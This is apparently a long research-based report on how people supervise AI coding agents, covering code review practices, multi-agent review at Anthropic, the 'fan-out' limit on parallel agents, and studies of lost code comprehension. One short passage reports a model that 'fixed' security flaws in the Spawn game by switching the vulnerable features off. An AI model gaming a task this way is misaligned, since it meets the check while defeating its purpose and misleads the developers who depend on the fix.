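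Release counts are a limited measure too, because one release may contain a single correction or a year's work. A website that puts changes live every day may never publish a release, so the shop could fix its discounts, refunds and logins without one. A developer who puts more into each release would appear less productive than they are. The count therefore can't show how much the software improved, or how much of the delay comes from review rather than testing, marketing or deciding what to build.

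Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The researchers could judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

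### The dispute over reading every line

Some developers still read all the code. One interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line in serious projects, because his coworkers make decisions in meetings that depend on his knowing exactly how the code works. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the software security group OWASP and from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, also require a person to review every pull request, for reasons of security and responsibility.

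Willison sees the essential skill as giving an agent confident instructions and then confidently verifying that it followed them correctly. Sometimes that means reviewing every line, but he considers this one method among several. ezyang (2026) similarly treats review as a stand-in for the more basic question of whether it matters that the code is good. Code quality matters more when the code does something irreversible or has many users. A few projects have dropped human code review altogether.

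Osmani takes a middle position in *Agentic Code Quality*. Osmani considers leaving the code unread acceptable for a prototype without users, but when more is at stake, automated checks have to review any diffs that a person doesn't read.

Developers disagree about review partly because they want different things from it. For example, testing a login limit on two servers gives better evidence that it works than reading the code, but it won't prepare a developer to answer questions about the code in a meeting. Reading every line may be a waste of effort for finding faults, but there may be no good substitute for it as a way to know the code.

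The time a review takes matters too. The login change takes half an hour to read and protects every customer's account, so the developer may as well read all of it. The same effort is harder to justify for the tenth change of the day, especially if it only moves a button on the wish-list page.

### Matching each change to a check

Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further than most in deciding what people don't need to read. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the aim as the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of reverts or incidents. The team says that whether a person has read the code is an "imprecise proxy" (quoted by Willison), and prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it.

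paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, outlines the process. Claude first runs the tests, and a second instance of Claude that hasn't seen the earlier work reviews the diff. After the pull request opens, several agents search for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding, so that only those that survive reach the author. A separate security review and the automated tests can each block the merge. A classifier also rates the risk of the change and decides how many people must approve it, which can be none.

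The same approach would divide up the login limit like this:

| What could go wrong | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|
| Each server keeps its own count | An automated test with two running servers |
| Simultaneous guesses get past the limit | A test that sends 200 guesses at once, if someone thinks of it |
| A reply reveals who has an account | An automated comparison of the replies |
| The message confuses blocked customers | A person who tries the page |
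| Fifteen minutes is too long to wait | The shop's owner or its support staff |

Reading every line would help with the first three risks and do little for the others. The hard part is listing the risks in the left-hand column. Someone who knows the shop still has to do this, because a risk that nobody lists gets no check.

Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic also released several new models in those months, so the review process may explain only part of the improvement. The team aims to cut any human review that doesn't affect reverts or incidents. This may also cut reading that helps people understand the system or keeps the code maintainable, because the loss wouldn't show up in either figure for a long time.

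Few teams could copy the process without first building the checks it depends on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison also quotes, argues that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people. His safeguards include automated style rules, tests that operate the whole product, and programs that run daily to feed it unexpected input. He warns that without these, a team can end up with messy code that is hard to maintain.

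### Review by a second model

All the AI reviewers in that process are Claude. paddo considers this a weakness, because a model may overlook the same kinds of mistake in review that it makes in writing. In his own records, he found 51 cases where a second model, sometimes from a different company, had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them.

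That is a strong argument for a second review, but less clearly one for using a different model. Another run of Claude might have found some of the same bugs, and paddo's records, which cover only one developer's projects, don't include that comparison.

AI review finds things that hurried people miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced a team of reviewing agents. The system found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. Developers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong, although a finding can be correct and still not worth fixing. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, much less than two hours of an engineer's time.

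Developers elsewhere are less satisfied. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 42% reported nitpicking that often. Most thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their own reviews. But those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI. Someone also has to check the AI's comments, and a wrong one can be convincing enough that a developer changes correct code.

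A reviewing model can also make the code worse by asking for too much. Willison has Claude and GPT look for flaws in each other's work, and has run into the same over-engineering that Anthropic's engineers had with their source control system. A model told to find flaws will usually find some, and the authoring agent will usually fix whatever the reviewer reports. Each fix adds code that the reviewer can criticise in the next round. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

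The makers of Spawn, an online game that agents develop largely by themselves, had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. According to their account, which Willison quotes, the model secured the vulnerable features by switching them off.

OpenAI designed its review agent to raise fewer false alarms, even though this means it misses some real faults. It reasons that developers bypass a tool that bothers them too often. A supervisor can get some of the same benefit by giving the reviewing model the specification, including its non-goals, and asking it to support every finding with a concrete case that fails. For the login limit, the developer can test the finding "200 simultaneous guesses get past the block", but can ignore a warning that the shop might one day need a separate service for counting passwords, because it gives no failing case.

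## How many agents one person can supervise

While an agent works on the login limit, the shop's developer has perhaps 15 minutes to spare and could start a second agent on the wish-list page. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly run several agents at once. The interviewees typically started another agent because they were waiting for the last one. Extra agents help only while the developer can keep up with their questions and finished work. Research on robots offers a way to estimate that limit.

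### The fan-out measure

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is roughly how long a person then needs to get it going again.

```
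fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort
        = neglect time / interaction effort + 1
```

The division gives the number of robots that can work unattended while the person deals with one, and the "plus one" is the robot they are dealing with. A driver can't leave a moving car unattended for long, so the car's neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about one.

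Suppose a coding agent works unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the supervisor's time for review and new instructions. The fan-out is 30/10 + 1, or four agents. The supervisor spends 10 minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first just as it finishes its next run.

But someone who switches from the login limit to the refund code first has to remember the task and what they had decided. If this takes five minutes, each agent needs 15 minutes of attention and the fan-out falls to 30/15 + 1, or three.

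The supervisor is now busy all the time and gets through four runs an hour. Faster agents wouldn't increase that rate. If each run took 15 minutes instead of 30, two agents would fill the supervisor's time. A supervisor with many agents may just have slow ones, so reducing the time the supervisor spends on each run is more useful than adding agents.

Longer runs raise the fan-out only if they don't also take longer to review. The table includes five minutes of reorientation in both columns.

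| Length of each run | Agents, if review always takes 10 minutes | Agents, if review takes a third as long as the run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 3.4 |
| 2 hours | 9 | 3.7 |
| 4 hours | 17 | 3.8 |

In the last column, longer runs let the supervisor reorient less often for the same amount of work, but the number of agents never reaches four. Run length matters because agents are working alone for longer, as Anthropic found in its Claude Code records. A supervisor gets the full benefit of longer runs only if a four-hour run takes no longer to check than a short one, for instance because automated tests do most of the checking.

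A developer who reads changes carefully has little time for a second agent. If an agent needs 15 minutes to make the login change and the developer needs 30 minutes to read it, the fan-out is 15/30 + 1, or 1.5.

### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that the supervisor can tell whether an agent is still working acceptably. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end. A coding agent that is building the wrong solution also looks productive.

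It also assumes that there is enough suitable work. Sending five robots after two targets is pointless, and a team with two independent tasks has little use for five agents. Longer unattended runs don't help if they take much longer to set up. If a one-hour run takes an hour to specify, the fan-out is at most two.

The most doubtful assumption is that each interaction takes the same time regardless of the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. The first two steps take longer with more robots. They think regaining context is probably the largest factor in the limit on how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots are.

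*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. The formula predicted the pattern fairly well, but the researchers had to change how they measured unattended time. They had first let robots run until they got stuck, which gave times that were much too long because users stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot.

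The researchers also varied the robots' speed. As one type of robot went from slow to fast, the average number of active robots fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the estimated effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter. This fits the idea that each interaction takes more effort when a person is tracking more machines.

A newer version of the measure accounts for trust. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability limits how many robots one operator can supervise, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate diverges from the robot's ability. They found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. A supervisor who checks a 30-minute run after 15 minutes may have good reasons, but can handle fewer agents as a result.

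Agents also rarely finish at convenient moments. With perfect timing, four agents that each run for 30 minutes and then need ten minutes of attention would complete six runs an hour. If both times vary randomly around those averages, following an exponential distribution, the four would complete an average of 4.8 runs an hour according to queueing theory, because the supervisor would sometimes be idle and at other times have several agents waiting. A fifth agent would raise output to only 5.3 runs an hour and leave more finished work waiting.

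### How many agents people run

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people, eight of whom usually ran three agent sessions at once. Most worked with two to four, and the most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight. One also described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. All 14 came from the researchers' own organisation and half were PhD interns, so they may not be typical of software teams.

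Most Codex users run fewer than three agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's own records and found that just over a tenth of users ran three or more at once at some point each week. Even those users may have done so only briefly.

Some well-known practitioners run many more. In January 2026, Osmani described running four or five agents in the background and three to five more in sessions that needed close involvement. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, ran five sessions in his terminal and five to ten in a browser. Osmani considers Cherny's setup extreme and recommends a handful of background agents for most people. In *The Code Agent Orchestra* (2026), Osmani puts the best size for a team of cooperating agents at three to five, partly because each additional agent increases the cost of AI use.

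These counts depend heavily on the work. By November 2025, Willison had probably never run more than six agents at once, and those six had the same prompt and were making the same kind of upgrade to six small projects, so he hardly had to reorient himself between them. He wrote on his blog that he could review and merge only one significant change at a time when the work varied, as Gergely Orosz reports in *New trend*. Ronacher told Orosz that he had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review".

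Orosz suspects that senior engineers will find parallel work easier, because many already review several colleagues' projects and make progress between interruptions. That is plausible, but a colleague can usually explain a change and remember it a week later, so the reviewer has less to work out and remember.

### Switching and fatigue

Several of Long and colleagues' interviewees found parallel work tiring. One said that juggling different features left the brain "fried quickly". Another concentrated on one window and then "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in the other. Participants also returned to sessions to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which left none of the idle time that had made parallel work attractive.

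In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of respondents found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding. Only understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written scored higher, at 59%. The question about tracking doesn't distinguish between using several agents and using one that changes many files, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from parallel work.

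Among the same respondents, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half (101 of 203) reported both. This is possible because an agent can take away hours of typing and leave a shorter day made up almost entirely of checking and deciding. One respondent said the shift from writing to reviewing "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

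Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing something else also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was moderate (0.34, where 1 is perfect). These developers were also more likely to doubt their own way of working when they saw how productive others were with agents. The survey can't show which of these came first, and people who already disliked their work may find all of it more tiring.

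Because people tire, short tests are also a poor guide to how many agents someone can supervise all day. Olsen and Wood found that many of their first participants kept fewer robots active than they could have managed, apparently because supervising several was hard work. The numbers rose when the researchers made the task a race with cash prizes. The fan-outs of 5.1 and 9.1 come from those races, and people probably could not have sustained them for eight hours.

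### An experiment with a dashboard

Few studies have directly measured the supervision of parallel coding agents. The closest is an experiment by Long and colleagues, who built a tool called ParallelPilot. The tool identifies which tasks depend on each other, logs each session, and shows on one screen which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. Two of the tasks changed the same file, and one depended on the result of another, so starting all six at once would have caused problems.

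| Result, averaged over 16 developers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The developers completed tasks 63% faster with the tool and said they were much better at noticing when an agent needed them. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the supervisor still has to understand the work well enough to fix the problem.

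Some participants thought they knew less about the work when they used the tool. Without it, they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing whenever they switched, and two said this refreshed their memory. One described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Another noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work. In the fan-out formula, time spent reorienting reduces the number of agents one person can supervise, but reorienting also helps supervisors retain context.

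People could probably handle fewer agents in ordinary work than in the experiment, because nobody in the experiment had to review or merge any code. The experiment also tested the researchers' own tool, and most participants had little experience with parallel agents. Part of the gain may come from good planning advice that anyone could follow. The tool came with a short video on supervision strategies, and of the eight developers who started with the tool, six applied what they had learned when they later worked without it.

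### Arrangements that raise the limit

Choosing independent tasks is the most important step. In the shop, the login limit and the refund code have little to do with each other, so two agents can work on them at the same time. The refund code and the tests for the discount rules are a worse pair, because a decision about one may change the other. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

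Separating the tasks well takes knowledge of the code. ParallelPilot can detect when two tasks change the same file, which saves time, but a supervisor who always leaves this analysis to a tool gets less practice seeing how the parts of the system connect.

Agents working in the same folder can interfere with each other, even on independent tasks. Many developers therefore use Git worktrees, which give each agent its own folder and version of the code. Osmani recommends worktrees and a separate pull request for each agent. The supervisor then has several versions of the system to remember, none of which contains all the new work. The login change and the refund change may each pass their tests and still fail together, so someone has to test the combined version.

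Developers can also lose track of the copies themselves. In February 2026, Willison joked that he had reached "parallel agent psychosis" because he couldn't find a feature he had built the day before. It had been in a temporary folder and vanished when his computer crashed, but Claude Code recovered it from the session logs. Steinberger tried worktrees but went back to running most of his three to eight agents in one folder, which he found faster.

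A single queue for questions and finished work saves the supervisor from searching through windows, but the order of the queue matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. They prove that no method of scoring each agent separately always gives the best order.

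In their model, a delayed answer does little harm while the agent still has other work to do, so the supervisor should usually give priority to urgent tasks whose agents are stuck. Agents should also ask early, while they can still get on with something else. In 864 simulated cases, the researchers' method for coordinating questions reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31%, compared with three simpler rules. But the model assigns the same penalty to every answer. A real supervisor may do better to answer two questions about the discount rules in a row than to answer one about the login page in between.

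A queue also reduces how much context the supervisor retains, because it shows only what the agents ask about or hand over. Olsen and Goodrich warned that automatic selection could even make reorientation take longer if the person doesn't understand why the system picked a particular robot. A queue entry could therefore include the original request, the decisions so far and the reason the agent stopped.

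Finally, a supervisor can work closely on one difficult task and leave several routine ones to agents in the background, as participants in the interviews by Long and colleagues commonly did. The programmer Geoffrey Litt, whom Willison quotes, compares this to a surgeon operating while a support team handles preparation and secondary tasks. Litt's agents write documentation, fix clearly specified bugs and make rough attempts at big changes, often while he is at lunch or asleep.

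The shop's developer could work on the refund code this way while other agents add tests and build the wish-list page. The developer would then understand the refund code well but not the rest, though that lack of understanding matters little for a prototype. A limit on open work also helps. With a limit of three open tasks, the developer has to review or discard one before starting a fourth agent.

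## How much understanding is lost when agents write the code

A developer who leaves routine tasks to agents will know some parts of the system less well than others. Researchers have begun to measure this loss by having people build something with AI help and then testing what they know about it. Of five experiments that compared more AI help with less, three found a clear loss of understanding and two found no reliable difference. People who used the same tool also differed widely in how much they understood afterwards.

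### Questions about one's own code

The study closest to ordinary work with an agent is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). It gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot that explained syntax and offered snippets of a few lines but would not write the game for them.

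The students then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code. A language model adapted the questions to each student's program, and the students could no longer see their code except for any snippet included in a question.

The agent group built more accurate games in less time, but they got only about two-thirds of the questions right, compared with well over four-fifths for the chatbot group.

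| Kind of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the game if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second kind of question, so the agent group could barely recognise their own code. Those questions partly test memory, and a supervisor can look code up, so the 23-point gap on questions about what the code was for is more worrying.

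The last row shows no real difference. Those questions may have been too easy, or the agent users may have understood how the game behaved without knowing the code behind it. Similarly, the shop's developer could know that a blocked customer must wait 15 minutes without knowing which lines do the counting.

The agent users finished sooner, so part of the gap may come from their spending less time with the code. This matters for explaining the result but matters less to supervisors, who use agents largely to save that time.

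The finished games also revealed little about who understood them. When using the agent, students with weaker programming backgrounds built games about as accurate as stronger students' games, but did worse on the questions. A team that looks only at whether code works could therefore easily misjudge who can maintain it.

### Extending the code without the agent

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three things to their games: a win for occupying all four corners, colours for the symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot. The agent group's extensions were about four percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If poor understanding were all that mattered, that group should have done worse.

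Balepur and colleagues explain this with two effects that roughly cancel out. In their statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with a more accurate game and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. Another six or so points in the agent group's favour could be due to chance. Without the better starting code, the agent group would have been roughly 14 points behind.

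This reversal is less certain than the quiz results. The researchers randomly assigned only the tools, so students who understood their code may have extended it well because they were better programmers, although the model adjusts for their scores on an earlier programming quiz. The agent group also had only five minutes to practise with the chatbot, which the others had already used for the whole first task.

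Still, the explanation makes sense, because good code is easier to change, even for someone who doesn't know it well. An agent that writes good code therefore offsets some of the loss of understanding it causes. Storey's student team, which got stuck on simple changes, lacked that understanding and may not have had good code to make up for it.

### Finding planted errors

Supervisors usually step in because something is wrong. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academic staff and professional developers found errors in code they wrote, code they generated and code they had never seen.

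Each participant wrote one short Java function by hand and produced another with an AI chat. They read only the description of a third. The researchers checked that the first two functions worked, then planted four errors in each and five in a ready-made version of the third. A typical error would be changing `failures >= 5` to `failures > 5` in the shop's login limit, which gives an attacker one extra guess.

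| Average result | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for task, order and experience | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People were therefore 20% faster in their own code than in generated code and found 11% more errors. The researchers didn't test speed and errors found separately. They tested time per error, which combines the two, and all three differences between the kinds of code were statistically significant. The difference between generated and unseen code was very clear, but the difference between self-written and generated code only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.043). If there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 23 such experiments.

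By this measure, generated code was much closer to self-written code than to unfamiliar code. Writing prompts and checking the results evidently taught people something about the code.

The loss was also small compared with the time saved. Participants needed about 25 minutes to write a function by hand and 14.5 with the AI, so they saved about ten minutes of writing and spent 30 seconds longer searching for errors. But they missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In the shop's refund code, one missed error could easily waste more than ten minutes.

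Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in code they wrote themselves, but for only 34% of those they found in generated code. They took the test in the same session, and nobody knows how large the gap would be a month later, when they would have forgotten much of both.

Participants didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking. The researchers found no obvious difference in how people verified the two kinds of code, and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described his approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

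People could judge their own understanding to some extent. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both functions, 12 said they understood their own code better, 18 rated both the same and three said they understood the generated code better. Those who rated their understanding higher tended to find errors faster. In the game experiment, students who said they understood their code also generally did better on the questions about it.

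### Learning an unfamiliar library

Supervisors also need to learn new tools, and AI help makes it easy to finish a task without learning them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Nearly all had at least four years of coding experience.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI chat that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

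The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is only about 15. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

The AI group gained little in return for the understanding they lost. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, although all of them completed the second exercise and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some of the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

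The largest gap was in debugging, which is the skill a supervisor needs when an agent gets stuck. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to practice, because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which people with AI often didn't have to do. They suspect that an agent would reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because using an agent takes even less thought.

Such experiments are hard to run because people often use AI when they have agreed not to. In the researchers' first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the group without AI used it anyway. The researchers then switched to a platform that let them check screen recordings.

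### Experiments that found no clear difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two similar features to an existing sports website, the first by hand and the second with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. The students answered 48% of the comprehension questions correctly with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

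With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a real loss of understanding. The order of the tasks may also have hidden one, because everyone had already worked on the website for half an hour before using Copilot, which should have raised their second score. Tiredness could have lowered it, though. The study does show that a large gain in output brought no measurable gain in understanding. Ten of the 15 said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the website's code.

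Oertel and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 developers worked on unfamiliar code. The developers understood the code about as well with AI as without it. But those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it, and struggled when they had to explain the code or apply what they knew to a new task.

Averages like these can hide opposite outcomes. If some people use AI to avoid thinking about the code and others use it to investigate the code, a small study may find no overall effect.

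### Ways of working that preserve understanding

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the people who had AI and identified six ways of using it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
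| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the first three rows learned about as much as the average person without AI, or more. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors but fixed them on their own, and still finished sooner than most. The people in the last row took longer and learned less. They asked the AI many questions, but mostly to get past problems rather than understand them.

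The groups are small, and the best score comes from a group of two. Participants also chose their own way of working, so someone who is curious about a library may both ask more questions and remember more of the answers.

Other experiments found similar patterns. In the game experiment, 27 students used an agent. Six of them at some point accepted changes automatically, by sending the next prompt without reviewing the last edit, and they averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78%. Students who copied requirements from the task into their prompts averaged 65%, while those who translated them into technical terms, such as which page element should show the game score, averaged 74%. Some students appear in more than one of these groups.

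Students who reviewed each file had also scored higher on the programming quiz at the start, so reviewing explains only part of their advantage. Even they knew less about their code than the average student in the chatbot group. Careful review seems to recover some, but perhaps not all, of the understanding that comes from writing code.

People took longer to find each planted error if more of the AI's lines ended up in their final code, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. When both were true, the slowdown was larger than the two would predict separately. People who rated themselves more proficient with AI tools were also slower.

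In the Copilot study, comprehension was related to what students did after the code appeared. The eight students with higher comprehension scores went straight from writing or inserting code to looking it over 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the seven with lower scores. The lower-scoring group spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, three times as much as the others. Apparently, people need to check how the code fits into the program as well as read what the AI writes.

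Asking for explanations had less consistent results. Both students in the library experiment's best group asked for them, but the six students who asked the agent to explain the game's code averaged only 64%, slightly below those who copied requirements. These six may have asked because they were already confused. Such requests also made up only about 5% of all prompts.

In these studies, low-effort prompts and automatic acceptance are associated with poor comprehension. None of the studies assigned people to work in a particular way, so the reason may be that good programmers are more likely to check the code. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same agent and requiring a random half to approve changes file by file.

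### Experienced developers on a larger program

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed more realistic work. Ten developers with at least three years of professional experience used an agent to add a tournament creation form to a golf application they had never seen. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes, and 136 automated tests measured their progress. After each task, they explained their process and how the solution worked. The researchers graded these explanations against the code each developer had produced, with up to 14 points for the first two tasks.

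One developer's code passed 112 tests, but he scored zero for understanding. "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files," he said. He asked the agent to check its own work in nearly 30% of his prompts. Another developer, whose code passed only 31 tests, scored 10 points for understanding. He watched the agent for 38% of the session, compared with 12% for the first developer.

The other eight were less extreme. Four passed an average of 104.5 tests and scored an average of 10.8 points, while the other four averaged 43.5 tests and 8.5 points. For most of the ten, success and understanding went together, and even the four who passed fewer tests could explain much of what they had built.

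The four who did well on both measures spent just 1.5% of their time in the source files. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work and checked the running application more than anyone else. This suggests that people can understand a change without reading the source files from top to bottom. But the agent's panel also shows edits as they happen, so watching it may involve reading quite a lot of code. A screen recording also can't show whether someone is paying attention.

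The study can't measure how much understanding these developers lost by using an agent, because nobody did the tasks without one. Ten people are also too few to show that watching the agent causes better understanding. The study is still useful because the developer with 112 passed tests shows that an experienced professional can build a substantial feature in an unfamiliar program and be unable to explain any of it.

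### From experiments to everyday work

The conditions in these experiments differ from a supervisor's daily work in several ways.

| Study | Participants | AI help | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent or restricted chatbot, both using GPT-4.1 | A game in three files |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Chat with Qwen3-32B | One function per task |
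| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Chat with GPT-4o | Two short exercises |
| *Faster but Not Wiser* | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | 3,818 lines |
| *Beyond the Prompt* | 10 experienced developers | Agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 67,000 lines |

The reliance on students is probably not the most serious problem. The loss in the library experiment appeared at every level of experience, and in the search for errors, people who had worked professionally for longer were slightly slower.

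The models tested matter more, since all of them are well behind those of late 2026. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its user has fewer reasons to look at the code and learn from it. It can also take on far more work at once. But its code may be closer to what a developer expects, and so easier to follow. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Most of them tested chats or assistants whose users had to insert at least some of the code themselves, so the results may understate how much understanding is lost with an agent.

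A larger program could also either widen or narrow the gap. Several participants in the error search thought the gap would be small for a single function and grow quickly in a larger program. But supervisors of large programs have always worked with code they didn't write. They need to know what the parts are for and how they fit together, and they rarely need to recognise a particular snippet. Most of the experiments tested this broader understanding only briefly, if at all.

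In the survey of 203 working developers who use agents by Wu and colleagues, half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions, were somewhat more likely to say they approved such code. Both correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.22), and the survey's other eight supervision activities showed no clear link. Among participants recruited through social media and referrals, the evidence was too uncertain to establish a link.

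The survey can't show which comes first. Tired or interrupted developers may approve code just to be done with it. Wu and colleagues propose to test this explanation. But developers who approve code they don't understand may also find the next change harder to supervise, because they know less about the program it changes. If both are true, each hurried approval makes the next one more likely.

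## Keeping enough understanding to intervene

People disagree about how much a supervisor needs to know about code that agents write, and the answer differs between parts of a system.

### How much understanding is enough

In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) suggests that people should read an agent's code so that they can participate in the project. A project consists of many runs, and someone has to think of what to do next, which takes "a rich set of concepts" about how the system works. Most people would say they read the code to decide whether it is correct, but Litt thinks this reason is losing force because agents keep getting better at checking their own work.

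An agent may soon test the shop's login limit more thoroughly than the developer could, but understanding the code would still help the developer decide what to build next. For example, the limit records failed logins in a database table, which the shop could use to warn customers whose accounts are under attack. A developer who doesn't know the table exists is unlikely to think of this. Willison describes the same problem in some of his own projects. He had agents add whole features without reviewing the code, which worked surprisingly well until he could no longer decide with confidence where to take the projects next.

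In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar objects that "debt" makes a reasonable choice sound like a failing. People take out mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay cash for it, and financiers call debt leverage. A start-up that doesn't yet know what customers want may do well to try more ideas and understand less of its code. Haldar adds that programming has always advanced by letting people forget things; hardly anyone reads the machine instructions their compiler produces. He wants people to choose which layer to understand, when, and in how much detail, depending on the decision they face.

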